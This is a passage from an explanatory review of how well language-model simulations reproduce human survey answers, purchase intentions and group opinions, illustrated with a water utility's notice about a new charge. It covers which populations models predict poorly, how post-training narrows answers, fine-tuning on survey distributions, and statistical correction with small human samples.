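The simulation turned refusals into interest, though it didn't invent purchases. Where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The error was largest after a sales pitch. Across buyers and non-buyers, 45% of real replies to a pitch showed someone considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Training sales staff or software on such simulations would teach them that pressure works much better than it does. The result was similar when a DeepSeek model wrote the messages. In every case, a language model rather than a person judged which stage of buying each reply showed.

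Chen also told Claude that the customer might be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to answer. On a scale where each stage counts as one point, the simulation then overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.10 points instead of 0.40, but it now understated buyers' interest by 0.19 points. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion may be too harsh. The simulation saw only the earlier part of each conversation and couldn't know who would eventually pay. A customer's real next message often contains a new hint about that. Even a simulation that predicted the next message as well as the available information allowed would therefore make future non-buyers look somewhat too keen and future buyers not keen enough. Non-buyers made up about 72% of all the customers, and if the two errors are weighted by the real shares of non-buyers and buyers,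 they nearly cancel:

0.72 × 0.10 − 0.28 × 0.19 ≈ 0.02

The instruction may thus have corrected the average quite well without enabling the simulation to predict which customers would walk away. The utility could try the same instruction when simulating replies to a payment request, but it would still need real replies to check whether the corrected share of refusals is right for its own customers.

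### Purchase intentions

The best-known success in this area is predicting what people say they would buy. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans saw descriptions of new personal care products and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy them. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer as simulated consumers with the same demographics.

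When the researchers asked for a number, the models nearly always gave a cautious 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. So the researchers let the models answer in words. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each rating, ranging from "unlikely to buy" to "likely to buy". The closer the answer was to a statement, the more probability that statement's rating received. An answer such as "I'd probably try it" might count mostly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

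The widely quoted result is 90%, which PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* turned into a headline. But the simulation didn't get 90% of answers right. The figure is a ratio of two correlations:

(correlation between people and simulation) / (correlation between two groups of people)

Both correlations compare the products' average ratings. Maier and colleagues estimated the correlation between groups of people by repeatedly splitting each survey's participants into two random halves, and got roughly 0.8. GPT-4o's average ratings had a correlation of about 0.72 with the real ones, and dividing 0.72 by 0.8 gives 90%.

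A perfect forecast could exceed the correlation between the two halves of the participants, which Maier and colleagues treat as the highest a simulation could achieve. Each half has its own sampling noise, which lowers that correlation, but a forecast of the products' true averages would have none. If the correlation between the halves is 0.8, such a forecast would have an expected correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, with either half, and would score 112%. GPT-4o ranked these products well, but it was therefore further from the limit than "90%" suggests.

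The ranking depended on more than broad product categories. A conventional statistical model trained on half the surveys, using demographics and a few product features such as price tier, scored 65% on the other half, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. But the researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. The simulated averages also differed more between products than the real ones did, so a company could overestimate the advantage of its best idea.

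As in the climate experiments, realistic answers were not necessarily useful. Without the demographic descriptions, Gemini's ratings came closer to the human distribution (a similarity of 0.91 instead of 0.82, where 1 is identical), but its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%. It rated nearly every product positively, much as people did, and hardly distinguished one from another.

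These numbers don't measure sales, because the products were hypothetical and participants could say they would buy one without spending anything. Maier and colleagues note that simulated consumers don't capture the real circumstances of a purchase, such as a limited budget or exposure to advertising. If the utility simulated how many customers say they will pay the new charge on time, it still wouldn't know how many would pay late, even with a score of 90% on this measure. It could check the simulation against its billing records, which show how customers behaved after earlier increases.

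## Which populations are predicted worst, and why

A simulation can be accurate for the water utility's customers as a whole but badly wrong about some of them. It can get a group's average wrong, exaggerate the difference between groups, make people within a group too alike (variance compression), or mispredict how a message affects a group. The table below uses invented data to show how a simulation can have one of these errors without the other three. Equal numbers of renters and homeowners rate the fairness of the charge from 0 to 100 before reading the notice.

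| | Renters' average | Homeowners' average | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | Notice's effect on renters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Simulation A | 60 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Simulation B | 55 | 35 | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| Simulation C | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Simulation D | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

Simulation A shows both groups as too content but gets the gap between them and the effect right. Simulation B has the right overall average, 45, but doubles the gap. Simulation C has both averages right but leaves out the angriest customers. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 12% of real renters rate the charge below 20, while almost none of the simulated ones do. Simulation D would pass any comparison with an ordinary survey, but it wrongly predicts that the notice will have no effect on renters.

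Most of the evidence concerns averages and variety in people's answers. Researchers have the least evidence about effects on particular groups, because measuring them takes a randomized experiment with many people from each group. The few results so far aren't encouraging. GPT-4 recovered fewer than half of the interactions in published psychology experiments. In the 62-country climate experiment, the groups whose answers models predicted least accurately weren't the ones for which they predicted effects least accurately.

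### Scores for specific groups

For the broadest comparison so far, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and had 45 models predict what share of a group chose each answer. They scored each prediction against a guess that every answer is equally popular:

score = 100 × (1 − prediction's distance from the real shares / equal shares' distance from the real shares)

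The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. Suppose 70% of customers accept the charge and 30% oppose it. Equal shares are off by 20 points and a prediction of 62% and 38% is off by 8, so the prediction scores 60. (In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when people are evenly split.)

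The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and scores rose steadily with model size, so current models may well do better. Extra reasoning before answering didn't improve scores.

For five of the best models, Hu and colleagues also compared predictions for the general population with predictions for people who shared one trait.

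| Trait that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These drops probably overstate the usual problem, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most. The small drop for gender may have little to do with skill, since a model can ignore gender without losing accuracy when men and women answer alike. Hu and colleagues tested one trait at a time to keep the groups large enough, so the scores don't cover combinations such as elderly renters on low incomes.

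### Countries

Two benchmarks from 2023 began the systematic study of whose opinions models reproduce. OpinionQA compared models with groups of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA compared them with the populations of different countries. According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), models trained on human feedback leaned to the left of American groups and matched people aged 65 and over poorly, and in the comparison across countries, models' answers were closest to those of the United States and some European and South American countries.

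In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered as a "typical person" expressed values like those of Catholic European countries. Naming another country in the prompt moved their answers only part of the way towards that country's values.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined how a country's name affects simulated survey answers. Two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 questions from a round of the European Social Survey as 685 people from each of its 30 countries. When Qwen knew only a person's age and gender, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 on the median question. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Further facts about the person, such as education, income and politics, brought no consistent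 gain.

Within a country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the real people they represented. The median correlation was at most 0.028, whereas a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. The model seems to infer one typical response from the country's name and apply it to everyone who lives there.

Even that expectation was less useful than existing surveys. Wang predicted each country's answers by averaging the real answers from its neighbours. This ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did, and its typical error was 5.6% of the scale, compared with Qwen's 18.0%. A utility with no survey of its own might do better to use one from a nearby town than to simulate its customers.

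Some errors that look like ignorance of a population occur because the prompt doesn't explain the answer scale. Qwen, given only the range of numbers, ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. On 10 of these, a high number meant disagreement. When Wang stated in words what the two ends of the scale meant, most of the reversals disappeared. The utility can do the same by adding one line to its prompt.

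### Uneven training text

A model can learn little about people who rarely appear in its training text. If that is the main reason models predict some groups worse than others, predictions for those people should improve more slowly as models trained on similar text get larger. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They first compared 85 models that shared a design and a text collection but differed in size and training computation. Models trained with more computation predicted survey answers better overall.

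They then evaluated 35 larger models from several developers, with up to 70 billion parameters, and combined each model's scores on standard benchmarks into one measure of general ability. This measure explained 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. A model with higher benchmark scores is therefore likely to predict Canadians better, but the scores are very little help in judging how well it predicts Pakistanis.

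To look for the cause, Ziems and colleagues counted how often a large sample of web text mentioned each population's ten biggest metropolitan areas. The more mentions a population's cities had, the more closely accuracy for that population followed the models' general ability (a rank correlation of 0.8). This supports the idea that uneven coverage in training text is a cause, but doesn't settle it. There were only 17 populations, and often-mentioned places may differ from the others in wealth or in how much English their people use. The 35 models were also trained on various text collections, not just the one the researchers sampled.

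More computation may improve predictions even for the populations with the weakest results. Across the 85 matched models, predictions for Myanmar improved clearly with computation, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times as much could bring the remaining error near zero. But this estimate extends the trend well beyond the models they used to measure it, and they warn against treating such figures as precise forecasts.

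### Post-training that narrows answers

Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, which have learned from text but have not been trained as assistants. Most models then go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The first stage is usually instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as answers became more divided and vanished at about 0.8 on a scale of disagreement from 0 (everybody gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common). On a question with two options, 0.8 is roughly a 75%–25% split. Above that, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

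The likely reason is that a base model is trained to give some probability to every answer people actually write, including the unusual ones. Post-training instead rewards the model for producing a preferred answer, which it can do by giving that answer nearly every time. Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning added 6.5 points to the score directly, probably through better instruction-following, and subtracted 1.7 points by narrowing the answers. Tuned models are therefore still the better choice on average, but the narrowing does the most harm on questions like a disputed water charge.

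Ziaei found that the narrowing can be much worse for some populations. She followed Llama 3.1 70B through the post-training that turned it into Tulu 3, using World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. The table gives the ratio of the spread of simulated answers to the spread of real ones, so 1 is ideal.

| Stage | Answers correct | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
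|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After all post-training | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Instruction tuning removed about half of the overall variety in the model's answers and hardly changed their accuracy. The base model's answers varied too much and its misses were larger on average, so some of its variety was probably noise.

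The gap between the two sets of countries was absent in the base model and appeared with instruction tuning, so uneven training text can't be the only cause. Uneven text and tuning may work together, if a tuned model gives one standard answer more often for populations that its training text covers less. But a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, showed almost no gap at any stage, so the gap also depends on the model.

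Accuracy can give no sign that a model's answers vary less than real people's. Ziaei also trained a version of Tulu 3 on survey answers. It correctly predicted 60.9% of Nigerians' answers and 53.5% of British people's, which makes Nigerians look easier to predict. But its answers for Nigerians had only 11% of the real spread, compared with 87% for the British. It came close to giving all Nigerians the same answer to each question, and that answer was often the most common one.

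The most extreme case was a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, with answers from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered 1 for all 1,544 people in 11 countries, and so did GPT-4o, but the real average in Kenya was 3.44. An organisation planning a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude from this simulation that nobody needed persuading. Making the trained model choose its words more randomly changed fewer than 4% of its answers, so it didn't restore the variety.

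### An outsider's picture of a group

A persona prompt can also lead a model to answer as outsiders think a group's members would, instead of as the members themselves would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants*, with 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers then measured which set of answers the models' answers resembled more.

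One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the same problem affected non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but White people much less. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

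Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to the fact that people seldom state their own race or disability when they write, so text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. White Americans rarely mention being White, which would explain why the models' answers for them were so poor on the question about their own lives. The researchers tested the idea by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre. For Black men and women, this mostly brought the answers closer to what members of the group had written.

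The models also understated the variety within each group. Real non-binary participants, for example, described varied preferences about pronouns, while the simulated ones kept mentioning the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three.

All four models date from 2023, and newer ones may produce fewer crude stereotypes. The outsider effect also didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic. Later researchers have studied such judgements with far more texts and raters.

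### Who finds a text offensive

People from different groups can react differently to the same words. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a collection of texts with ratings and details about each rater. Black raters found the same online comments more offensive than other groups did, and people over 60 found them more offensive than middle-aged people did. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly.

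A model could in principle reproduce these differences if the prompt named the rater's group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. The table covers ratings of how offensive comments are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, and how far naming the group shifted the ratings of instruction-tuned models.

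| Group | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the real difference for Black raters by about half and predicted one for women that did not exist. Describing the rater as Black also made the predictions less accurate for Black raters than giving no description. The added error was equivalent to moving three in ten predictions one step further from the real ratings on the raters' five-point scale. Larger models matched people better overall, but the descriptions did not help them more than they helped smaller models.

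Naming a group can improve a model's predictions even if the model has no accurate information about that group. When models rated the politeness of emails, their ratings were far too low before a group was named. Naming almost any group raised the ratings and brought them closer to people's, but only 5 of the 11 descriptions moved them in the direction in which the group really differed.

Occhipinti and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, because naming a group improved the base models' predictions for every race and gender they tested. The comparison somewhat favors the base models, because their predictions were worse to begin with and had more room to improve. Still, the result is consistent with Ziaei's finding that tuning changes how a model represents some groups more than others.

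Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, report a more favourable average result from POPQUORN and two other collections. Describing the rater made almost no difference to predictions for individuals, which were right 58.7% of the time without a description and 58.9% with one (50% is chance). For predictions of the share of a group that would find a text offensive, the mean squared error fell from 0.263 without descriptions to 0.230 with them. These figures combine all the groups, so the descriptions could have made predictions worse for some of them.

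Individuals gain so little because raters within a group disagree nearly as much as raters from different groups. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's judgements of the same text. An individual judgement consists of three parts:

judgement = how most people see the text + the group's difference + the person's own difference

Describing a person's group to a model can help it predict how the group differs from other people, but not how the person differs from the rest of the group, which is usually a much larger difference. Averaging over many people cancels most of the individual differences, so a small improvement in predicting the group difference becomes visible. The utility might therefore learn something from a prediction of how many older customers will find a sentence insulting, but almost nothing from a prediction about one particular older customer.

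Some of the improvement occurs regardless of which group the prompt names. Mentioning any rater's background seems to make a model less likely to predict that everybody will agree. For 37% of the texts, models given no descriptions estimated that fewer than a tenth of people would object, but this was true of only 17%. With descriptions, the models made this estimate for about 27% of the texts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models could predict when a particular text would offend a group more or less than that group's general tendency would suggest. The best version was less than four percentage points better than chance. This suggests that a utility may struggle to use a model to spot the one sentence in its notice that will upset a particular group, although the check didn't measure a message's effect on a group.

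*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that describing the rater's gender, generation and race to a model raised the rank correlation between its safety ratings of images and people's ratings from 0.024 to 0.23. The paper calls this improvement small and inconsistent.

Asking a model what share of a group will react a certain way can work better than asking it to play one member at a time. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the judgements of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own yes-or-no judgements. Models were also more accurate than people who made the same estimate, including members of the group.

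The comparison with three to five women sets a low bar, though. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the typical error of an average of four judgements is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 4) ≈ 0.24,

or 24 percentage points. An estimate that good can separate a harmless notice from an outrageous one, but it can't show whether 20% or 40% of women will object. Amin and colleagues also found that the errors grew as groups became narrower or rarer. And people were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

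### Groups with little or no test data

All these comparisons require enough people from a group to answer the same questions. Ziems and colleagues used a survey question for a group only if at least 30 of its members had answered. Such a test excludes smaller groups, so it can't measure how badly a model predicts them. People who never go online are hard to reach through web panels and also write none of the web text that models learn from.

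Children are almost entirely missing from this research. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, for example, could recruit only members of Generation Z who were 18 or older, although the youngest were about 10 at the time. A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no study that compared a model's predictions with the reactions of children or of people in acute crisis. Good results for adults in ordinary circumstances are weak evidence about either group, because a child may misunderstand a message that an adult finds clear, and a person in crisis may react to a single word in the message.

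The closest evidence comes from studies of people with particular conditions. Ziems and colleagues also had models predict choices in psychology experiments. In one comparing people with and without amnesia, generally more capable models did no better than weaker ones. In another, on mental illness, accuracy was hard to predict from model size. The researchers suggest that the participants may have differed too much from the people represented in the models' training text. In *AttuneBench*, models were also less accurate at identifying the moods of the few participants with a mental health diagnosis.

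An overall accuracy score can't reveal errors for such small groups. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 customers in a utility's survey are close to losing their homes, and a simulation rates their acceptance of the charge 40 points too high. The error moves the overall average by only 0.4 points. Checking the 10 customers separately would show the utility that something was wrong, but only roughly how wrong, because with a standard deviation of 25 points their average has a standard error of about 8. For a more precise estimate, the utility would have to survey more of these customers, perhaps finding them with the help of a debt advice service.

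## What training and correction with human data can repair

A utility that has surveyed some of its customers can improve a model's predictions by fine-tuning the model on their answers or by using the answers to correct its estimates afterwards. Fine-tuning may help with messages and groups that nobody has surveyed yet, but this isn't guaranteed. Statistical correction has a guarantee, but only for the population and the message that the human sample covers.

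### Training on a distribution of answers

A model fine-tuned on each group's most common answer learns to give that answer nearly every time. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on the share of a group that chose each option instead. One survey question asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The prompt names a group, such as people living in the South, and the model assigns a probability to every option from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Training then penalizes the difference from the group's real answers:

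penalty = Σ real share × ln(real share / predicted share)

Suppose 60% of renters accept the water charge and 40% oppose it. A prediction of 60% and 40% has a penalty of 0, and an even split has a penalty of 0.02. A prediction of 95% and 5% gets the most common answer right but has a penalty of 0.56, because it assigns only 5% to an answer that 40% of renters gave. Training that reduces this penalty therefore counteracts variance compression.

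Suh and colleagues trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups. They tested the models on about 500 panel questions from surveys outside the training data and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table shows how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, so 0 is a perfect match.

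| | Panel questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, best demographic prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning cut the error by 32% on the panel questions and by 40% on the other survey. The remaining error is about three times what sampling noise alone would produce. More data of the same kind would reduce it only slowly. A quarter of the training questions gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to an error of 0.07.

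The gains also extended to groups missing from the training data. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed 45% of the gap between the prompted model and the human floor for age groups, which the researchers had left out of training, compared with 47% for the groups it had trained on. But the Americans in these age groups also belong to the regions, parties and income groups in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence about people whom such surveys rarely reach.

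### Training on experiments

Kolluri and colleagues trained the Socrates models on 170 of the 210 experiments in their collection and tested them on the other 40. In their best-known result, fine-tuning brought the predicted distributions 26% closer to the human ones. The table shows what that percentage compares.

| | Distance from human distribution | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.203 | 61.2% |
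| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown five similar answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Socrates (Qwen2.5-14B after training) | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

The untrained Qwen model predicted distributions no better than a guess that all answers are equally common, so it had plenty of room to improve. The trained model's gain is 13% over GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and only 6% over GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt.

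Accuracy for individuals fell, as we should expect when a model learns to vary its answers realistically. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, predicting the average for everybody misses by 20 points on average, while drawing a random rating from that same curve misses by 28. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Qwen to prefer a person's real answer to a different person's answer, individual accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the distance from the human distribution was 0.181. A utility has to decide whether it needs accurate predictions for individuals or a realistic distribution of answers before it trains a model.

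Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data included other parts of the same experiment. After training on three-quarters of the conditions (the versions of the material that different participants saw), a Llama model's distance on the remaining conditions fell 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. The model had learned how people answer those particular questions. Since most messages change answers only slightly, it could have done well by predicting that a new message would have no effect.

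The Socrates scores all measure how closely predicted distributions resemble real ones, not the accuracy of predicted treatment effects. In the climate experiments that Li and Ji simulated, resemblance was a poor indicator of whether the predicted effects were accurate. The training data also come entirely from American samples and closed questions.

### Centaur and Chiron

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on over 10 million choices by 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on new participants and new experiments, and claimed that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

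Hullman and colleagues cite that claim as an example of generalizing too far from a sample of successful tests. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, arguing that a model trained only to predict choices can learn shortcuts that work for particular tasks and fail on others. But they have a rival model to promote, and they haven't shown that Centaur fails in this way, because their main comparisons don't include it.

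Ye and colleagues trained Chiron, which is based on a Qwen3.6 model, on three tasks together: estimating psychological traits from what a person has written or answered, predicting that person's other answers, and simulating the participants in an experiment. Published experiments usually report averages, standard deviations and effects but not individual answers, so they took answers generated by language models and edited them until their statistics matched the published ones. They then trained Chiron to produce this whole range of answers from one description of the experiment.

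On 25 effects from experiments outside the training data, Chiron's average error was 0.224 SD. The same Qwen model had an average error of 0.798 SD before training, and GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had average errors between 1.254 and 3.895 SD. Chiron also predicted the direction of 90.5% of a larger set of effects correctly, compared with 79–83% for the others.

Errors as large as those of the three leading models come mostly from variance compression, meaning that the models' answers vary less than people's do. This inflates effects expressed in standard deviations. In one comparison the models' answers didn't vary at all. Training on varied answers repairs this directly. But an error of 0.224 SD is still more than twice the typical effect of a single message, so for a water notice, a forecast of no effect might well be more accurate. The test experiments came from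 management and psychology journals, where effects are often larger.

Chiron was also no better overall at predicting which effects would be statistically significant. It classified 34 of 53 comparisons correctly, compared with 31 to 36 for the other models. It correctly predicted no significant effect in 14 comparisons, while the others did so in only two to five, but it missed about ten real effects that the others found. A utility might still prefer Chiron if its main worry is paying for a useless message.

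### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the model to be accurate. Suppose a model predicts how all 40,000 of the utility's customers would rate the fairness of the charge, and the predictions average 58 out of 100. The utility then surveys 400 customers chosen at random. Their real ratings average 47, while the model's predictions for the same 400 people average 57. The corrected estimate is

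average prediction for everyone + average (rating − prediction) in the sample
= 58 + (47 − 57) = 48.

The model's bias cancels out. If every prediction were 10 points higher, the calculation would be 68 + (47 − 67), which is also 48. The predictions are used only to estimate how the 400 differ from customers in general. The model rates them 1 point less content, so the correction raises the survey result from 47 to 48.

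All of this depends on the sample coming from the same population as the predictions. Suppose the utility instead surveys 400 volunteers who visited its website. They are more content, with an average rating of 60, and the model happens to predict them well, with an average of 62. The gap is now −2 and the estimate is 58 − 2 = 56, although the true average is still 48. The size of the mistake is

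gap in the sample − gap among all customers = −2 − (−10) = 8 points.

If volunteers react differently from a utility's other customers, recruiting more of them won't reduce the resulting error, and the margin of error won't include it. Weighting the volunteers to resemble all customers can help, but only if the utility knows which characteristics make them different. A gap between predicted and actual reactions measured on last year's notice can mislead in the same way, because the model may misjudge this year's notice by a different amount.

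### How much precision the predictions add

The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it can be less precise than the survey alone. If customers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the survey of 400 has a standard error of 1.25 points. If the predictions vary as much as the ratings and correlate with them at 0.6, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.12 points. At a correlation of 0.2, which Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, the standard error rises to 1.58 points, and the utility would get a more precise estimate without the model. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when predictions and ratings vary equally, the correction improves precision only if their correlation is above 0.5.

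A refinement avoids the loss by using only part of the correction:

estimate = average rating in the sample + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it is the ordinary survey result. The best value at a correlation of 0.2 is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 47.2. When predictions are plentiful, the estimate is then as precise as a survey of

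number of people surveyed / (1 − correlation²)

people. For the utility's 400 customers, that is 417 at a correlation of 0.2 and 625 at 0.6.

Gains in practice have been closer to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions, combined with 100,000 simulated ones, were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Another application used two large surveys, and the gain there was at most 14%. By the formula above, gains of that size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35. Better models could raise that correlation, but only up to the limit set by people's own inconsistency.

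The same idea works in randomized experiments. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study trials in which researchers observe outcomes for some participants and have predictions for all of them. They derive several estimates of the treatment effect that remain unbiased under stated conditions on the design, and work out when the predictions make each estimate more precise. Some of these estimates adjust the correction separately for people who saw the message and people who didn't, while others use the difference between a person's predicted answers with and without the message.

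Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), also helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions. Even cheap predictions can cost more than they are worth. Suppose a company surveys 400 of its 40,000 customers at $5 per answer, and can predict an answer for 1 cent, with a correlation of 0.2 between predictions and real answers. Predicting the answers of all 40,000 customers would cost $400 and add as much information as 17 more survey answers, which would cost $85. Predicting the answers of the 400 surveyed customers and a random 4,000 others would cost $44 and add as much information as about 15 more survey answers, which would cost $75.

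Arbour and colleagues think experimenters don't need new methods and recommend adding the model's prediction to an ordinary regression, alongside facts such as age or past behaviour. If the predictions are useless, the regression gives them almost no weight and the estimate returns to the simple difference between the two groups. They found modest gains in a large collection of survey experiments, an email marketing test and an experiment on a technology platform. The gains were larger where the model could use text that is hard to turn into numbers.

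They also warn against using digital twins in place of a missing comparison group. Suppose the utility sends its notice to everybody, and customers rate the charge at 52. Without the notice they would have rated it at 50, but their digital twins overstate satisfaction and predict a rating of 60. The utility would conclude that the notice lowered ratings by 8 points, when it actually raised them by 2.

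### Why past resemblance isn't enough

Many researchers show that a model's answers resembled people's in earlier studies, then use the model instead of a human sample in a related study. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can't support a firm conclusion, however close the earlier resemblance was.

Building on the work of Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, they argue that a model can substitute for human participants only if the earlier tests are free of leakage and the model's errors in the new study leave the quantity of interest unchanged. For a treatment effect, even small errors must be the same on average with and without the message. Researchers need human answers from the new study to check this, and once they have enough of them, they no longer need the model as a substitute.

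Scientists often generalize from past cases, and Hullman and colleagues accept this when the researcher defines in advance which cases the conclusion covers and tests a random selection of them. The utility could combine five openings, five explanations, four lengths and two signatures into 200 possible notices, then test a random 20 on customers. The model's average error on those 20 is a fair estimate of its error on all 200, even if it had memorized some of them, provided that the utility didn't also use the 20 to choose its prompt. This estimate doesn't apply to notices outside the 200.

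Only one of the 53 studies in a review cited by Hullman and colleagues tested a model's predictions on new scenarios and compared them with human forecasts. In a large replication by Cui, Li and Zhou, the models' success rate for main effects dropped from 77% to 42% when the studies dealt with socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. This is a reason for caution about assuming, without testing, that a model that is accurate on some topics will be accurate on others.

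### Pilots and rankings

Simulations can still be useful before a human study, when a wrong answer does little harm. A simulated pilot can reveal a confusing question, suggest what to measure or help researchers choose which of many designs to try on people. Researchers don't have to treat its result as evidence about people, because the human study comes afterwards. Hullman and colleagues consider this use less risky, but they think it may not save effort.

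Whether it does depends on how researchers select from the simulated results. In the replication by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant among people. Suppose 10 of the utility's 100 draft notices really work, and it keeps every draft for which the simulation shows a significant effect. At those rates it would keep about 8 of the 10 good drafts and 75 of the 90 useless ones. Fewer than a tenth of the drafts it kept would work, no better than a random selection. (Both rates are the highest for any model, so a particular model might do better or worse.)

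Ranking drafts by predicted effect avoids this problem, but the order is only approximate. In one set of simulated social situations, including bargaining over a mug, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. A draft ranked third may therefore work no better than one ranked fourth. Hullman and colleagues suggest that research groups publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results, which would show how coarse the rankings are in each field.

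### Recovering a known effect

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines a more ambitious method, which uses earlier experiments to estimate how a model's predictions relate to people's behaviour, then applies that relationship to an experiment with model predictions but no human participants. The researchers work at Spotify, which would save time and money if the method worked.

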